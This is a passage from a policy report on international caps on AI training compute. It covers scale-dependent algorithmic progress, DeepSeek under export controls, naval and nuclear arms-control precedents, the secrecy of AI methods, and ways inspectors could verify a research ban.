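This matters for a cap because a scale-dependent method seems to keep improving as developers use more compute, even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, which they assume always saves the same factor of two. The models' efficiency therefore doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, but it rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM. Estimates of past progress that start from an old baseline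 include many gains of this kind, which stop when compute stops growing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings as pre-training progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. To offset progress of 1.5-fold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP after three years, which is eight times the cap needed to offset threefold annual progress.

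Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reaches a similar conclusion from the first version of the figures, which Gundlach and colleagues have since revised. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the transformer. Forethought infers that a hard cap on training runs would work better than its designers expected and that the case for banning algorithmic research is weaker than it seemed. The same reasoning counts against Plan A, whose growing stock of compute would allow larger experiments, making scale-dependent advances easier to notice and harder to suppress.

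There are good reasons not to treat 1.5-fold as settled:

- Gundlach and colleagues had little literature on how to scale up an LSTM, and better tuning might narrow its gap with the transformer.
- They left improvements in training data out of the total. They cite a rough estimate that better data saves up to a factor of three.
- Their study stops in 2023 and leaves out most of post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful system. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was worth about ten times as much pre-training compute.

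Nobody has cleanly measured how far the gains from post-training depend on scale. Forethought expects the dependence to be strong, because reasoning models learn by reinforcement, which rewards successful attempts at a problem, and a model too weak to ever succeed can't learn this way. If this is right, a low cap would block much of the recent progress. However, a developer who already has a capable model could still build on it under a cap on new pre-training runs.

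### Researchers in place of experiments

A state short of compute could also hire more researchers, who would choose experiments more carefully and get more out of each one. This would be a large change from current practice. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other training that did not go into a public product. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, also used much more compute on experiments than on final runs, even though they have less compute than the leaders and can borrow some of their ideas.

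Researchers might manage with fewer experiments, even though developers now spend heavily on them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here, σ is the percentage by which a developer would increase its compute per researcher, while keeping its research output the same, if researchers' wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a state can largely make up for missing chips by hiring more researchers. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of chips limits how much research the state can do, however many researchers it hires. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

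Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the inputs in a standard formula:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is compute for research, L is the labour of researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model gave 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. Their second gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so researchers and compute would be almost perfect complements.

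The two models use different inputs. In the first, the input is plain compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee, so compute and staff look like substitutes. In the second, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The companies did not replace these experiments with staff, so the two look like complements.

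The data don't show which model is better. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments nearly constant in the second model. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the model fits so well. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The 90% figure for OpenAI suggests that research took about nine times as much compute as final runs, not a third as much. A wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

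The effect of a cap depends heavily on the choice of σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* shows that with ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83), even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up progress only about thirtyfold. The table below applies the formula to a hundredfold cut in the compute input, with equal weight on both inputs. For σ = 0, this means a hundredfold cut in full-size experiments.

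| Elasticity σ | Research effort left, same number of researchers | Research effort left, three times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first model) | 35% | 102% |
| 1 | 10% | 17% |
| 0.83 (Forethought's example) | 6% | 8% |
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu's second model) | 1% | 1% |

In the first row, tripling the number of researchers makes up for the whole loss of compute. In the last row it achieves nothing.

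Newer work has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to researchers but leaves a full analysis to later research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI treaties, assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. With the same number of researchers, a hundredfold cut in research compute would then make progress ten times slower, as in the second row of the table.

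The second model is less reassuring for a treaty than it seems, because a cap on the size of training runs would ease the shortage of experiments. In that model, research is limited by how many experiments can be run at the size of the largest models. If a developer trains its largest model with 10²⁶ FLOP and uses nine times as much for experiments, it can run nine full-size experiments. If a treaty then limits each run to 10²⁴ FLOP but leaves the hardware alone, the developer can run 900 with the same compute. To keep the shortage as it was, the treaty would also have to cut research hardware a hundredfold.

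### What three caps would leave possible

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on each run would leave most algorithmic research possible. Every innovation in Barnett's catalogue fits under it, even when all the experiments in a paper count as a single run. Developers who kept their large clusters could test ideas at the full permitted size hundreds of times, but they would miss advances that only help above the cap. Efficiency would probably rise more slowly than threefold a year, since part of the past rate came from growing compute. If pre-training alone became 1.5 to 2.5 times more efficient each year, the parties would have to lower the cap to between 3 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²² FLOP after three years to offset this. Gains from post-training would require an even lower cap.

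At 10²² FLOP the losses are more serious: two-thirds of the catalogue fits within the limit, but only one of the eight innovations from 2024 does. Researchers could still find more efficient ways to do the same calculations and improvements that help at every scale. They could spot some scale-dependent advances by how the benefit grew across small runs, but they would have to guess how much those would help in larger ones. Monitoring also begins at 10²² FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so a state could do roughly this research without reporting its training runs, though the draft's research restrictions would still forbid much of it.

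Eight H100s could complete about 25 experiments of 10²² FLOP in a year, or more than 6,000 research programmes the size of the one behind the original transformer paper. A single run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them four years. A small team could do useful work with such a machine, but it would have to choose its larger experiments carefully. Hiring more people would help only if researchers can replace compute.

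A state could use many teams, however, and spread their experiments over a hundred buildings with eight chips each, because separate experiments don't need to share a machine. Together, the buildings could run about 2,500 experiments a year, each using 10²² FLOP, and small clusters are hard to find. A per-cluster hardware cap therefore restricts the size of secret experiments much more than their number. The state could find many promising methods this way, but it would still need a much larger run to learn which of them work at full scale.

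## What happened when quantity was limited before?

In October 2022, the United States stopped the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers could no longer legally buy the best hardware, but they still had researchers and money, so these export controls are the closest thing so far to a test of whether scarce compute pushes developers to improve their algorithms. In two older cases, both from arms control, states accepted limits on the size or number of their weapons and then built more capable weapons within those limits.

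### DeepSeek and the export controls

Nvidia responded to the controls by designing chips that stayed just within them. One was the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips. The United States banned the H800 as well a year later. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). Meta had used 30.84 million GPU-hours on the better H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Sanderson and colleagues describe as comparable to or worse than DeepSeek-V3.

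| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 2.788 million H800-hours | 30.84 million H100-hours |
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion of 671 billion | all 405 billion |
| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | about 15.6 trillion tokens |
| Total operations (estimate) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Operations per chip per second (estimate) | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |

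The estimates use the common rule that training takes six operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each parameter in use. By this rule, the two companies' chips ran at almost the same speed. DeepSeek needed fewer hours because its model, a mixture of experts, used about an eleventh as many parameters for each token.

Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token. One more expert handles every token. If the router keeps picking the same few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while the others wait. Developers usually corrected this with a penalty during training, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects only the router's choice. After every training step, DeepSeek lowered the bias slightly for overloaded experts and raised it slightly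 for underloaded ones.

The other techniques made this design practical on restricted chips:

- **8-bit arithmetic.** DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which speeds up the calculations and saves memory. It claims to have been the first to show that this works for an extremely large model.
- **Overlapping work.** The experts sit on different chips, so data has to travel between chips for every token. A scheduling method called DualPipe keeps the chips calculating while the data moves.
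- **Compressed attention.** A language model stores information about every earlier token while it writes. DeepSeek compresses this into a short list of numbers, which cuts the stored data by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

The overlapping work shows the clearest influence of the export controls, because it makes better use of the communication between chips, where the H800 is weak. Even so, it would be useful to anyone who spreads a model's experts over many machines.

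The training cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek warns that this excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure therefore measures the cost of using these methods once a developer has them, and is a poor guide to how much compute it took to find them.

Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is good evidence that the export controls constrained DeepSeek, but it doesn't show whether the company would have worked less on efficiency if it could have bought more chips.

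### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

The main idea behind the saving, mixture of experts, is older than the controls. Researchers at Google, which had no shortage of chips, applied it to language models in 2017 and had scaled it up by 2021. DeepSeek improved the design by using smaller and more numerous experts and a better way to balance them. Popp similarly suspected that part of the first surge in energy patents after the oil crisis came from existing ideas. Scarcity may have made DeepSeek quicker to adopt and refine a known method.

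Epoch AI does not consider the saving highly unusual and treats DeepSeek-V3 as another example of the existing trend, in which efficiency triples each year. But Llama and DeepSeek-V3 came out five months apart, which is long enough for a 1.6-fold saving at that rate, or about twofold at the faster rate Ho and colleagues estimated. An elevenfold saving would take more than two years at threefold a year, so the numbers fit the trend only if Llama was a poor point of comparison.

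Llama was probably a poor benchmark. Meta had chosen a dense design, which uses every parameter for every token, although mixture of experts was available. DeepSeek's saving therefore looks larger against Llama than it would against the most efficient American model of the time. Outsiders could not make that comparison properly because the leading American companies did not publish their training compute.

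If scarcity drives efficiency, Chinese developers, who were short of compute, should have become more efficient than American ones, who were not. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that they didn't. It finds no strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in DeepSeek's models or in Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It argues that researchers in both countries were already looking as hard as they could for ways to save compute, and that most claims of Chinese superiority come from miscounting chips. The essay doesn't cover the models that Chinese companies have released since.

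But equal efficiency would not prove that scarcity had no effect. According to the same essay, most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen by it. Suppose a chip shortage led a Chinese company to a better method and American companies copied it within months. Developers in both countries would become more efficient, so comparing them would not reveal the shortage's effect.

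*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. This change is just as hard to interpret, because Chinese developers could have narrowed the gap with better algorithms of their own, by copying American methods, or by using more compute than outsiders knew about.

Nobody has a reliable count of that compute. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, projects that China would have roughly 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and Chinese use of foreign cloud services through intermediaries. A forecast cited in the blog essay implies that smuggling would roughly triple the compute that China added in 2026. An analyst who misses two-thirds of a developer's compute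 will think the developer's algorithms are three times as efficient as they are.

This objection is weaker against DeepSeek-V3 than against claims about China as a whole. DeepSeek published the trained model, so anyone can confirm that it uses 37 billion parameters per token. The amount of training text is harder to check, but DeepSeek would have to have used more than eleven times as much as it reported to match Meta's total number of operations.

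Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is a more serious complication. DeepSeek says it used this method to pass on the reasoning skills of its own R1 series to DeepSeek-V3. Post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to train the teacher model. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on the outputs of its models. To the extent that DeepSeek-V3 learned from stronger models, its low training cost depended on compute that others had already used.

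The controls have also varied in strength. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured a 23.6-fold performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips, which changes in American policy could shrink to 3.54-fold. If scarcity drove Chinese work on efficiency, that work should slow relative to American work when better chips become available.

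On balance, DeepSeek shows that a company with two thousand second-best chips could build a model nearly as good as the leading ones of its day. Its example is much weaker evidence that a shortage of chips speeds up algorithmic progress.

### The laboratories that published

For a treaty, the most important fact about DeepSeek may be that it published its methods. Its report gives the equations for its attention method, the rule for balancing the experts, the scheduling method and the training costs. Anyone could download the finished model. An American company with far more chips could use the same methods, and Epoch AI expects the main ones to keep working at scales larger than anyone has tried.

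CSIS, by contrast, expects China to hide important breakthroughs until it has fully developed them, because the weaker side in an unequal contest has to control information. The United States might then learn of them one or two years late. CSIS also expects China to seek algorithms that need much less compute, since these would make the chip controls matter less. DeepSeek worked on this kind of algorithm and published it, which is a clear counterexample to the expected secrecy. However, published work is a biased sample, because it would not include a better method that another Chinese laboratory had kept secret.

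DeepSeek's openness makes sense for a company, because publishing can bring it a reputation, recruits and outside developers who build on its models. Publishing would be an odd choice for a state trying to gain on a rival, because once both sides adopt a method, their algorithms are equal again and the side with more chips regains the lead.

A mutual cap would also change the incentives in ways that export controls do not:

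- **The leader keeps moving under export controls.** American companies went on training larger models, so Chinese developers had results to aim at and outputs to learn from. Under a mutual cap nobody could legally go far ahead, and this help would dry up. Algorithmic progress might then be slower than the Chinese experience suggests.
- **Efficiency brings a different reward.** A Chinese company with better algorithms could hope to keep up with rivals who had more compute. If both sides have the same compute, better algorithms put one of them ahead.
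- **Openness costs more under a treaty.** China never agreed to the American controls, and DeepSeek gave up no legal allowance of compute by publishing. Under a tightening cap, the parties might respond to a published advance by lowering everyone's limit, including the inventor's.

The first difference makes DeepSeek a poor guide to how fast algorithms would improve under a treaty. The other two suggest that developers would be more secretive under a treaty than under export controls, so DeepSeek is also a poor guide to how open they would be.

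### From more weapons to better ones

Military history offers cases of rivalry between states. *Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) distinguishes two ways for a state to increase its military power. It can build more of the weapons it already has, which leads to a quantitative race, or replace them with new, more effective ones, which leads to a qualitative race. Most races contain some of each. In AI, buying more chips is the quantitative route and improving algorithms is close to the qualitative one.

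Huntington argued that innovation tends to favour the side with fewer weapons, at least for a time. His best example is the naval rivalry between France and Britain, in which no treaty limited either side. France could not match the number of British wooden warships, so it began to build ironclads in 1858. In May 1861 it had fifteen built or under construction, while Britain had seven. Britain had learned that February of a French building programme begun the previous autumn, and it replied with nine more ironclads. By 1866 Britain was ahead again, with nineteen to France's thirteen.

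Britain recovered because it had more industry and was free to use it. If the number of ships had been limited, Britain could not have answered French innovation by outbuilding France. Similarly, a state that falls behind in algorithms under a compute cap can't legally make up the difference with more chips, so a qualitative lead could last longer than it did in Huntington's examples.

### Ships under a weight limit

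The Washington treaty of 1922 restricted the number and size of the naval powers' battleships. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and Huntington describes a cruiser competition between the United States and Britain that lasted until the London treaty of 1930. So some of the rivalry moved from battleships to cruisers, without any new invention. A compute treaty that limited only training runs would similarly leave other uses of compute unlimited.

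Germany was under a stricter rule. The Treaty of Versailles allowed it to replace its old battleships, but no replacement could exceed 10,000 tons. The navy ordered the first replacement, the *Deutschland*, in 1928. It carried six 11-inch guns, while other powers' cruisers were limited to 8-inch guns. Diesel engines gave it a long range and a speed of about 26 knots. A magazine article of the period, *Welding of "Pocket" Battleship Saved 500 Tons for Arms*, explained that the builders had welded the hull plates instead of riveting them and used the saved weight for heavier guns and more powerful engines.

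Germany also cheated, so this wasn't purely a case of quality replacing quantity. The *Admiral Graf Spee*, the last of the three ships in the class, was nominally 10,000 tons but probably displaced 14,000, according to NZHistory's *Admiral Graf Spee*. Part of the difference may come from how the ship was measured, since ships weigh much more with fuel on board. Even if measurement explains half the difference, the ship was still 2,000 tons over the limit, four times the weight saved by welding.

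Rivals could see the ship's guns and estimate its speed, and a popular magazine had described the clever part of the design, but they could not easily determine the ship's true weight. Germany had thus concealed the quantity that the treaty limited, while the improvement in quality was fairly public. Under a compute cap, states can also hide chips, so a surprisingly capable model might owe more to undeclared hardware than to a secret algorithm.

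### Launchers and warheads

SALT I, the first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their long-range nuclear missiles, is a closer match for a compute cap. The 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based missiles for five years and capped the number on submarines. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, so both countries could fit their missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, an arrangement known as MIRV.

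The number of warheads, like effective compute, is the product of two factors: the number of missiles and the number of warheads on each. SALT I limited only the number of missiles. The United States kept its 1,054 land-based missiles through the 1970s but put three warheads on each of 550 of them, which doubled the total number of warheads on its land-based missiles to 2,154. The Soviet Union first tested MIRV in 1973 and soon deployed it on larger missiles, some of which could carry more warheads than the American ones.

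The freeze did not cause this, since the United States had begun to deploy MIRV in 1970, two years before the agreement. The editors who reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987 describe MIRV as an American response to Soviet progress in the number of land-based missiles, which fits his view that states turn to quality when they are losing an advantage in quantity. SALT I still allowed MIRV but ruled out the alternative of adding land-based missiles. Research on algorithmic efficiency was likewise well under way before anyone proposed a cap.

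The American lead did not last. Once the Soviet Union also had MIRV, one Soviet missile could threaten several American silos, and the same editors argue that this made America's land-based missiles outmoded. A state that invents a much better algorithm under a cap would run a similar risk if its rival soon found it too.

The negotiators chose to limit launchers because each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried. However, each side could follow the other's test flights, and nobody would rely on a new missile without testing it. SALT II, a 1979 agreement that never came into force, therefore counted every missile of a given type as carrying the largest number of warheads that type had released in a test.

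Algorithms have no convenient equivalent of the test flight. A training run with a method three times as efficient can use the same chips for the same number of hours as an ordinary run, so an inspector who counted only the operations would see no difference.

### Would rivals stay equal?

Huntington thought that qualitative races tend to keep rivals level. A new type of weapon makes the old stock less valuable, so he compared a qualitative race to a series of short sprints, each with a fresh start, and a quantitative race to a marathon. He also thought that secret breakthroughs rarely give one side a long lead, because scientists working separately on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and by his account it was only ten months behind with the hydrogen bomb. The atomic bomb is weaker evidence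 of independent discovery, because Soviet spies had supplied details of the American design.

His argument about simultaneous discovery applies fairly well to algorithms, particularly when both sides start from the same published research. The idea of a fresh start fits less well. A completely new design such as the transformer may make earlier work obsolete, but most improvements can be combined. DeepSeek-V3, for example, still uses rotary position embedding and the basic structure of the transformer. A laboratory that made a series of secret improvements could therefore build up its lead instead of starting over each time.

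Spending would not necessarily reveal a laboratory doing hidden work on algorithms. Huntington pointed out that qualitative arms races often leave military budgets flat, because the new weapons replace old ones. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships. He also noted that these races involve scientists and small specialised firms more than the general population. A state that moved money from chips to algorithms under a cap might likewise have a flat budget, with a few hundred people doing different work.

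His last reason for expecting equality was that a new weapon took several years to go from design to mass production. During that time, knowledge of it was bound to leak out, and the rival could start its own programme before the inventor had enough weapons to matter. An algorithm doesn't have to be manufactured, so once a state knows that a method works, it can copy the code to every suitable chip it owns. The slow part is the next training run, and DeepSeek's main run took less than two months.

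## Would the advances be kept secret, and could a rival find out?

A better algorithm needs no factory, so a state under a cap could be using it before anyone outside its laboratory knew. How long the advantage lasted would depend on how well the state kept the secret and how hard others looked for it.

### What publishing costs under a cap

Suppose a state has ten times its rival's compute and finds a method that triples algorithmic efficiency. While the method is secret, the state has thirty times the rival's effective compute. If it publishes the method, its lead falls back to ten times, which is still comfortable. If both states were instead under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and started with equally good algorithms, the secret method would give the inventor its only lead, a factor of three, and publishing it would bring the two states level again.

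Publishing may also lead to a lower cap, which would cancel the inventor's gain. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would further discourage publishing. It forbids states to publish banned research as well as to carry it out, so a paper describing a forbidden method would be evidence of a violation. Rivals might become suspicious today if a famous laboratory stopped publishing, but they would lose that clue under the agreement, because all laboratories would stop publishing such work, including any that secretly continued it.

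A government that wants the treaty to work could still publish a discovery so that the parties lower the cap, especially if it suspects that its rival already has the same method. Companies could still gain recruits, prestige and outside developers by sharing their work openly, as DeepSeek did, but only if the treaty allows that work.

Secrecy also wastes effort. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* cites an old objection that trade secrets slow innovation because companies may unknowingly work on the same project. If two states each made ten discoveries a year and five were the same, each state would have fifteen with open research but only ten with secret research. A hidden race could therefore raise efficiency more slowly than an open one with the same researchers.

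### How open is frontier research in 2026?

Companies can already use trade secrecy law to hide their algorithms. According to *Private Accountability*, trade secrecy has become the default protection for algorithms and source code, partly because copyright and patents protect them poorly. To qualify as a trade secret, information must not be generally known and must be valuable because others lack it, and its owner must take reasonable precautions to keep it secret.

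Much of what the leading developers know gets out anyway. In *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck doubts that AI companies have much "secret sauce". He points out that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones, although their developers have less compute and worse data. The developers of open-weight models also reveal many of their training methods, though they keep some details, such as the mix of training data, to themselves. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is quoted in Fast Company Middle East and puts the gap between open and closed models at about three to six months.

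That gap is a poor measure of how far apart the algorithms are. Open-weight developers have less compute, which widens the gap, but they have probably also trained their models on the outputs of closed ones, as Buck notes, which narrows it.

Closed companies reveal much less about the details. Buck says the public knows very little about how they shape a model's character or combine safety training with capability training. In 2026 an outsider can learn the general design of a leading model but not the full recipe.

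### What a spy could carry away

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, lists 44 routes by which an adversary might obtain a developer's methods. The twenty experts consulted for the report worried most about human sources: employees who take bribes, job applicants working for someone else, and people who talk too freely at conferences. They thought even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could use some of the routes, such as exposed passwords or former employees' knowledge.

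Some advances are small enough to remember. The experts said the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A new optimiser, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, may also fit in a few lines of mathematics.

Other advances are too big for anyone to memorise. A complete training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code, and a large set of training environments, the simulated tasks used to train reasoning models, is also too big. Engineering for a particular chip is hard to transfer even when it is public. Anyone can read how DeepSeek kept its chips busy while data moved between them, but a laboratory with different hardware would have to write and tune its own version.

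The most valuable methods are not the bulkiest, which makes secrecy harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect.

A large volume of secrets is also little protection against a thief who copies files. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including designs for custom hardware and software for advanced training.

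A stolen method is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it. Under a cap, the leading signatories would have all of these, so each could use a rival's methods soon after learning them.

### How long have methods stayed secret?

OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Buck dates the work behind it, known as Q*, to November 2023 or earlier, and OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. If the early versions delivered much of the tenfold gain that Gundlach and colleagues cite for reasoning models, OpenAI had a hidden efficiency lead for most of a year. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the method, so the company may not have realised it was ahead.

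Sometimes several companies hold the same secret. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, the rule for balancing model size against training text, before Google DeepMind published them. This fits Huntington's argument that scientists working separately often make the same discovery. However, AI researchers are not very isolated from one another. Buck, an outsider, says employees occasionally tell him what seem to be important company secrets.

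Abiri adds that a non-disclosure agreement can limit what a researcher reveals but can't stop them from using their experience in their next job. Hackers are another source of leaks. A 2023 breach at OpenAI exposed details of its internal development work.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, spreads capability more than methods. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out what makes it work so well. The answers to such prompts can help train another model, but they don't reveal how the developer trained the original so efficiently. A state can prevent distillation by keeping outsiders from using the model.

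Buck guesses that, overall, working inside a leading company is like seeing about 2.5 months into the future. This is a rough guide to how long an algorithmic secret lasts, because he was asking what would help someone make AI safer and considers algorithms the least important part of that. His guess also can't account for secrets he hasn't heard.

Suppose a rival learns of every method m months late and discovers nothing itself in the meantime. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, the leader's algorithms are g^(m/12) times as efficient as the rival's.

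| Delay before the rival learns of a method | Lead at 1.5x a year | Lead at 3x a year | Lead at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (Buck's guess about insiders) | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| 6 months (upper figure for open-weight models) | 1.2x | 1.7x | 2.4x |
| 10 months (o1) | 1.4x | 2.5x | 4.5x |
| 24 months (upper end of what CSIS expects of China) | 2.3x | 9x | 36x |

The commercial delays produce modest leads. To have a hundredfold lead, a state would need to stay more than four years ahead if efficiency tripled each year, or about two and a half years ahead if it grew sixfold a year. A single breakthrough as large as the transformer could give a bigger lead than these average rates would.

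A treaty would close some of the channels through which methods now spread. Scientists in a covert project would not move to a competitor or give talks, and outsiders could not query its models. But rival governments would spy harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the most serious kind of spying operation as one in which about 1,000 people work for several years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

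They think a laboratory could plausibly resist most such attacks, but that the precautions would be very burdensome. It might have to work in isolated buildings, restrict its researchers' travel and communication, and divide the work so that few people understand all of it. A determined state could probably keep a method secret for longer than OpenAI kept o1's method secret, but its researchers would make slower progress.

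### Looking for the machines

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Scher, the lead author of the MIRI agreement, has three kinds of violator in mind:

- **Covert state projects.** These are very good at security, may have secret data centres, and may be completely unknown to inspectors.
- **Established organisations.** Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek have the skills to break the rules, but inspectors know where they are and they generally obey the law.
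- **Rogue academics and small groups.** They have few resources and would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach to AI.

A hidden race between states would mainly involve covert projects, though a government could also use an established company as cover.

Inspectors can't count on finding the computers. About eight H100s were enough for roughly half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. He knows of no method that could reliably find all of them, though he did not study the question in depth.

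Koopmanschap and Barten explain that smaller facilities are harder to detect. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which stands out on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses about as much electricity as an ordinary mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. They also estimate that investigators would be unable to trace the owners of about a million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips.

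Scher notes that a covert project becomes easier to detect if it has to test its ideas at larger scale. A project that needs only small experiments leaves almost no physical trace, so inspectors would have to rely on other evidence.

### Looking for the people

Scher's catalogue contains 28 mechanisms in four groups. He points out that five of them, including all three in the last group, prevent violations instead of revealing them, so they aren't verification in the usual sense.

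| Group | Number of mechanisms | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Small teams whose members stay loyal |
| Monitoring declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Work done somewhere else |
| Checking how declared chips are used | 5 | Chips that nobody declared |
| Preventing the spread of models and methods | 3 | Anything that has already spread |

The first group depends mostly on people, because forbidden research currently needs experts and there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people matter to a research ban.

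Governments could follow the careers of many of these people. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the employment of anyone who used to do restricted research. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, is a cooperative precedent. If several well-known researchers left their posts without explanation, a rival would have good reason to investigate. However, tracking careers would not reveal a project staffed by recent graduates, or by researchers with convincing cover jobs.

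**Whistleblowers** and traditional intelligence gathering are the most promising sources of information about secret advances. An American programme for reporting financial crime offers informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for people who reveal secret AI projects, and asylum for them and their families. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also expect whistleblowers and interviews to work well, because both have strong precedents and can provide evidence about almost any kind of violation.

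A large project is much harder to keep secret than a small one. Suppose each person who understands the project has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. With n such people, the chance that nobody reports it in t years is 0.99^(n × t).

| People who understand the project | Chance of no report in one year | Chance of no report in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
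| 50 | 61% | 22% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.2% |

The 1% figure is invented, and real colleagues influence one another. A state could also choose loyal people, frighten them, and tell most of them very little. But the table shows why a large programme is hard to hide and a team of ten is not. Scher and colleagues reach the same view without this calculation, expecting a determined intelligence agency to notice a project with many researchers and AI chips, but not necessarily one with a few researchers and common hardware. So a lack of reports is weak evidence that a state is complying.

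**Interviews** would let inspectors question researchers who don't come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's government could send an observer to watch for misconduct. The observer might protect the researcher, but might also stop them from speaking freely.

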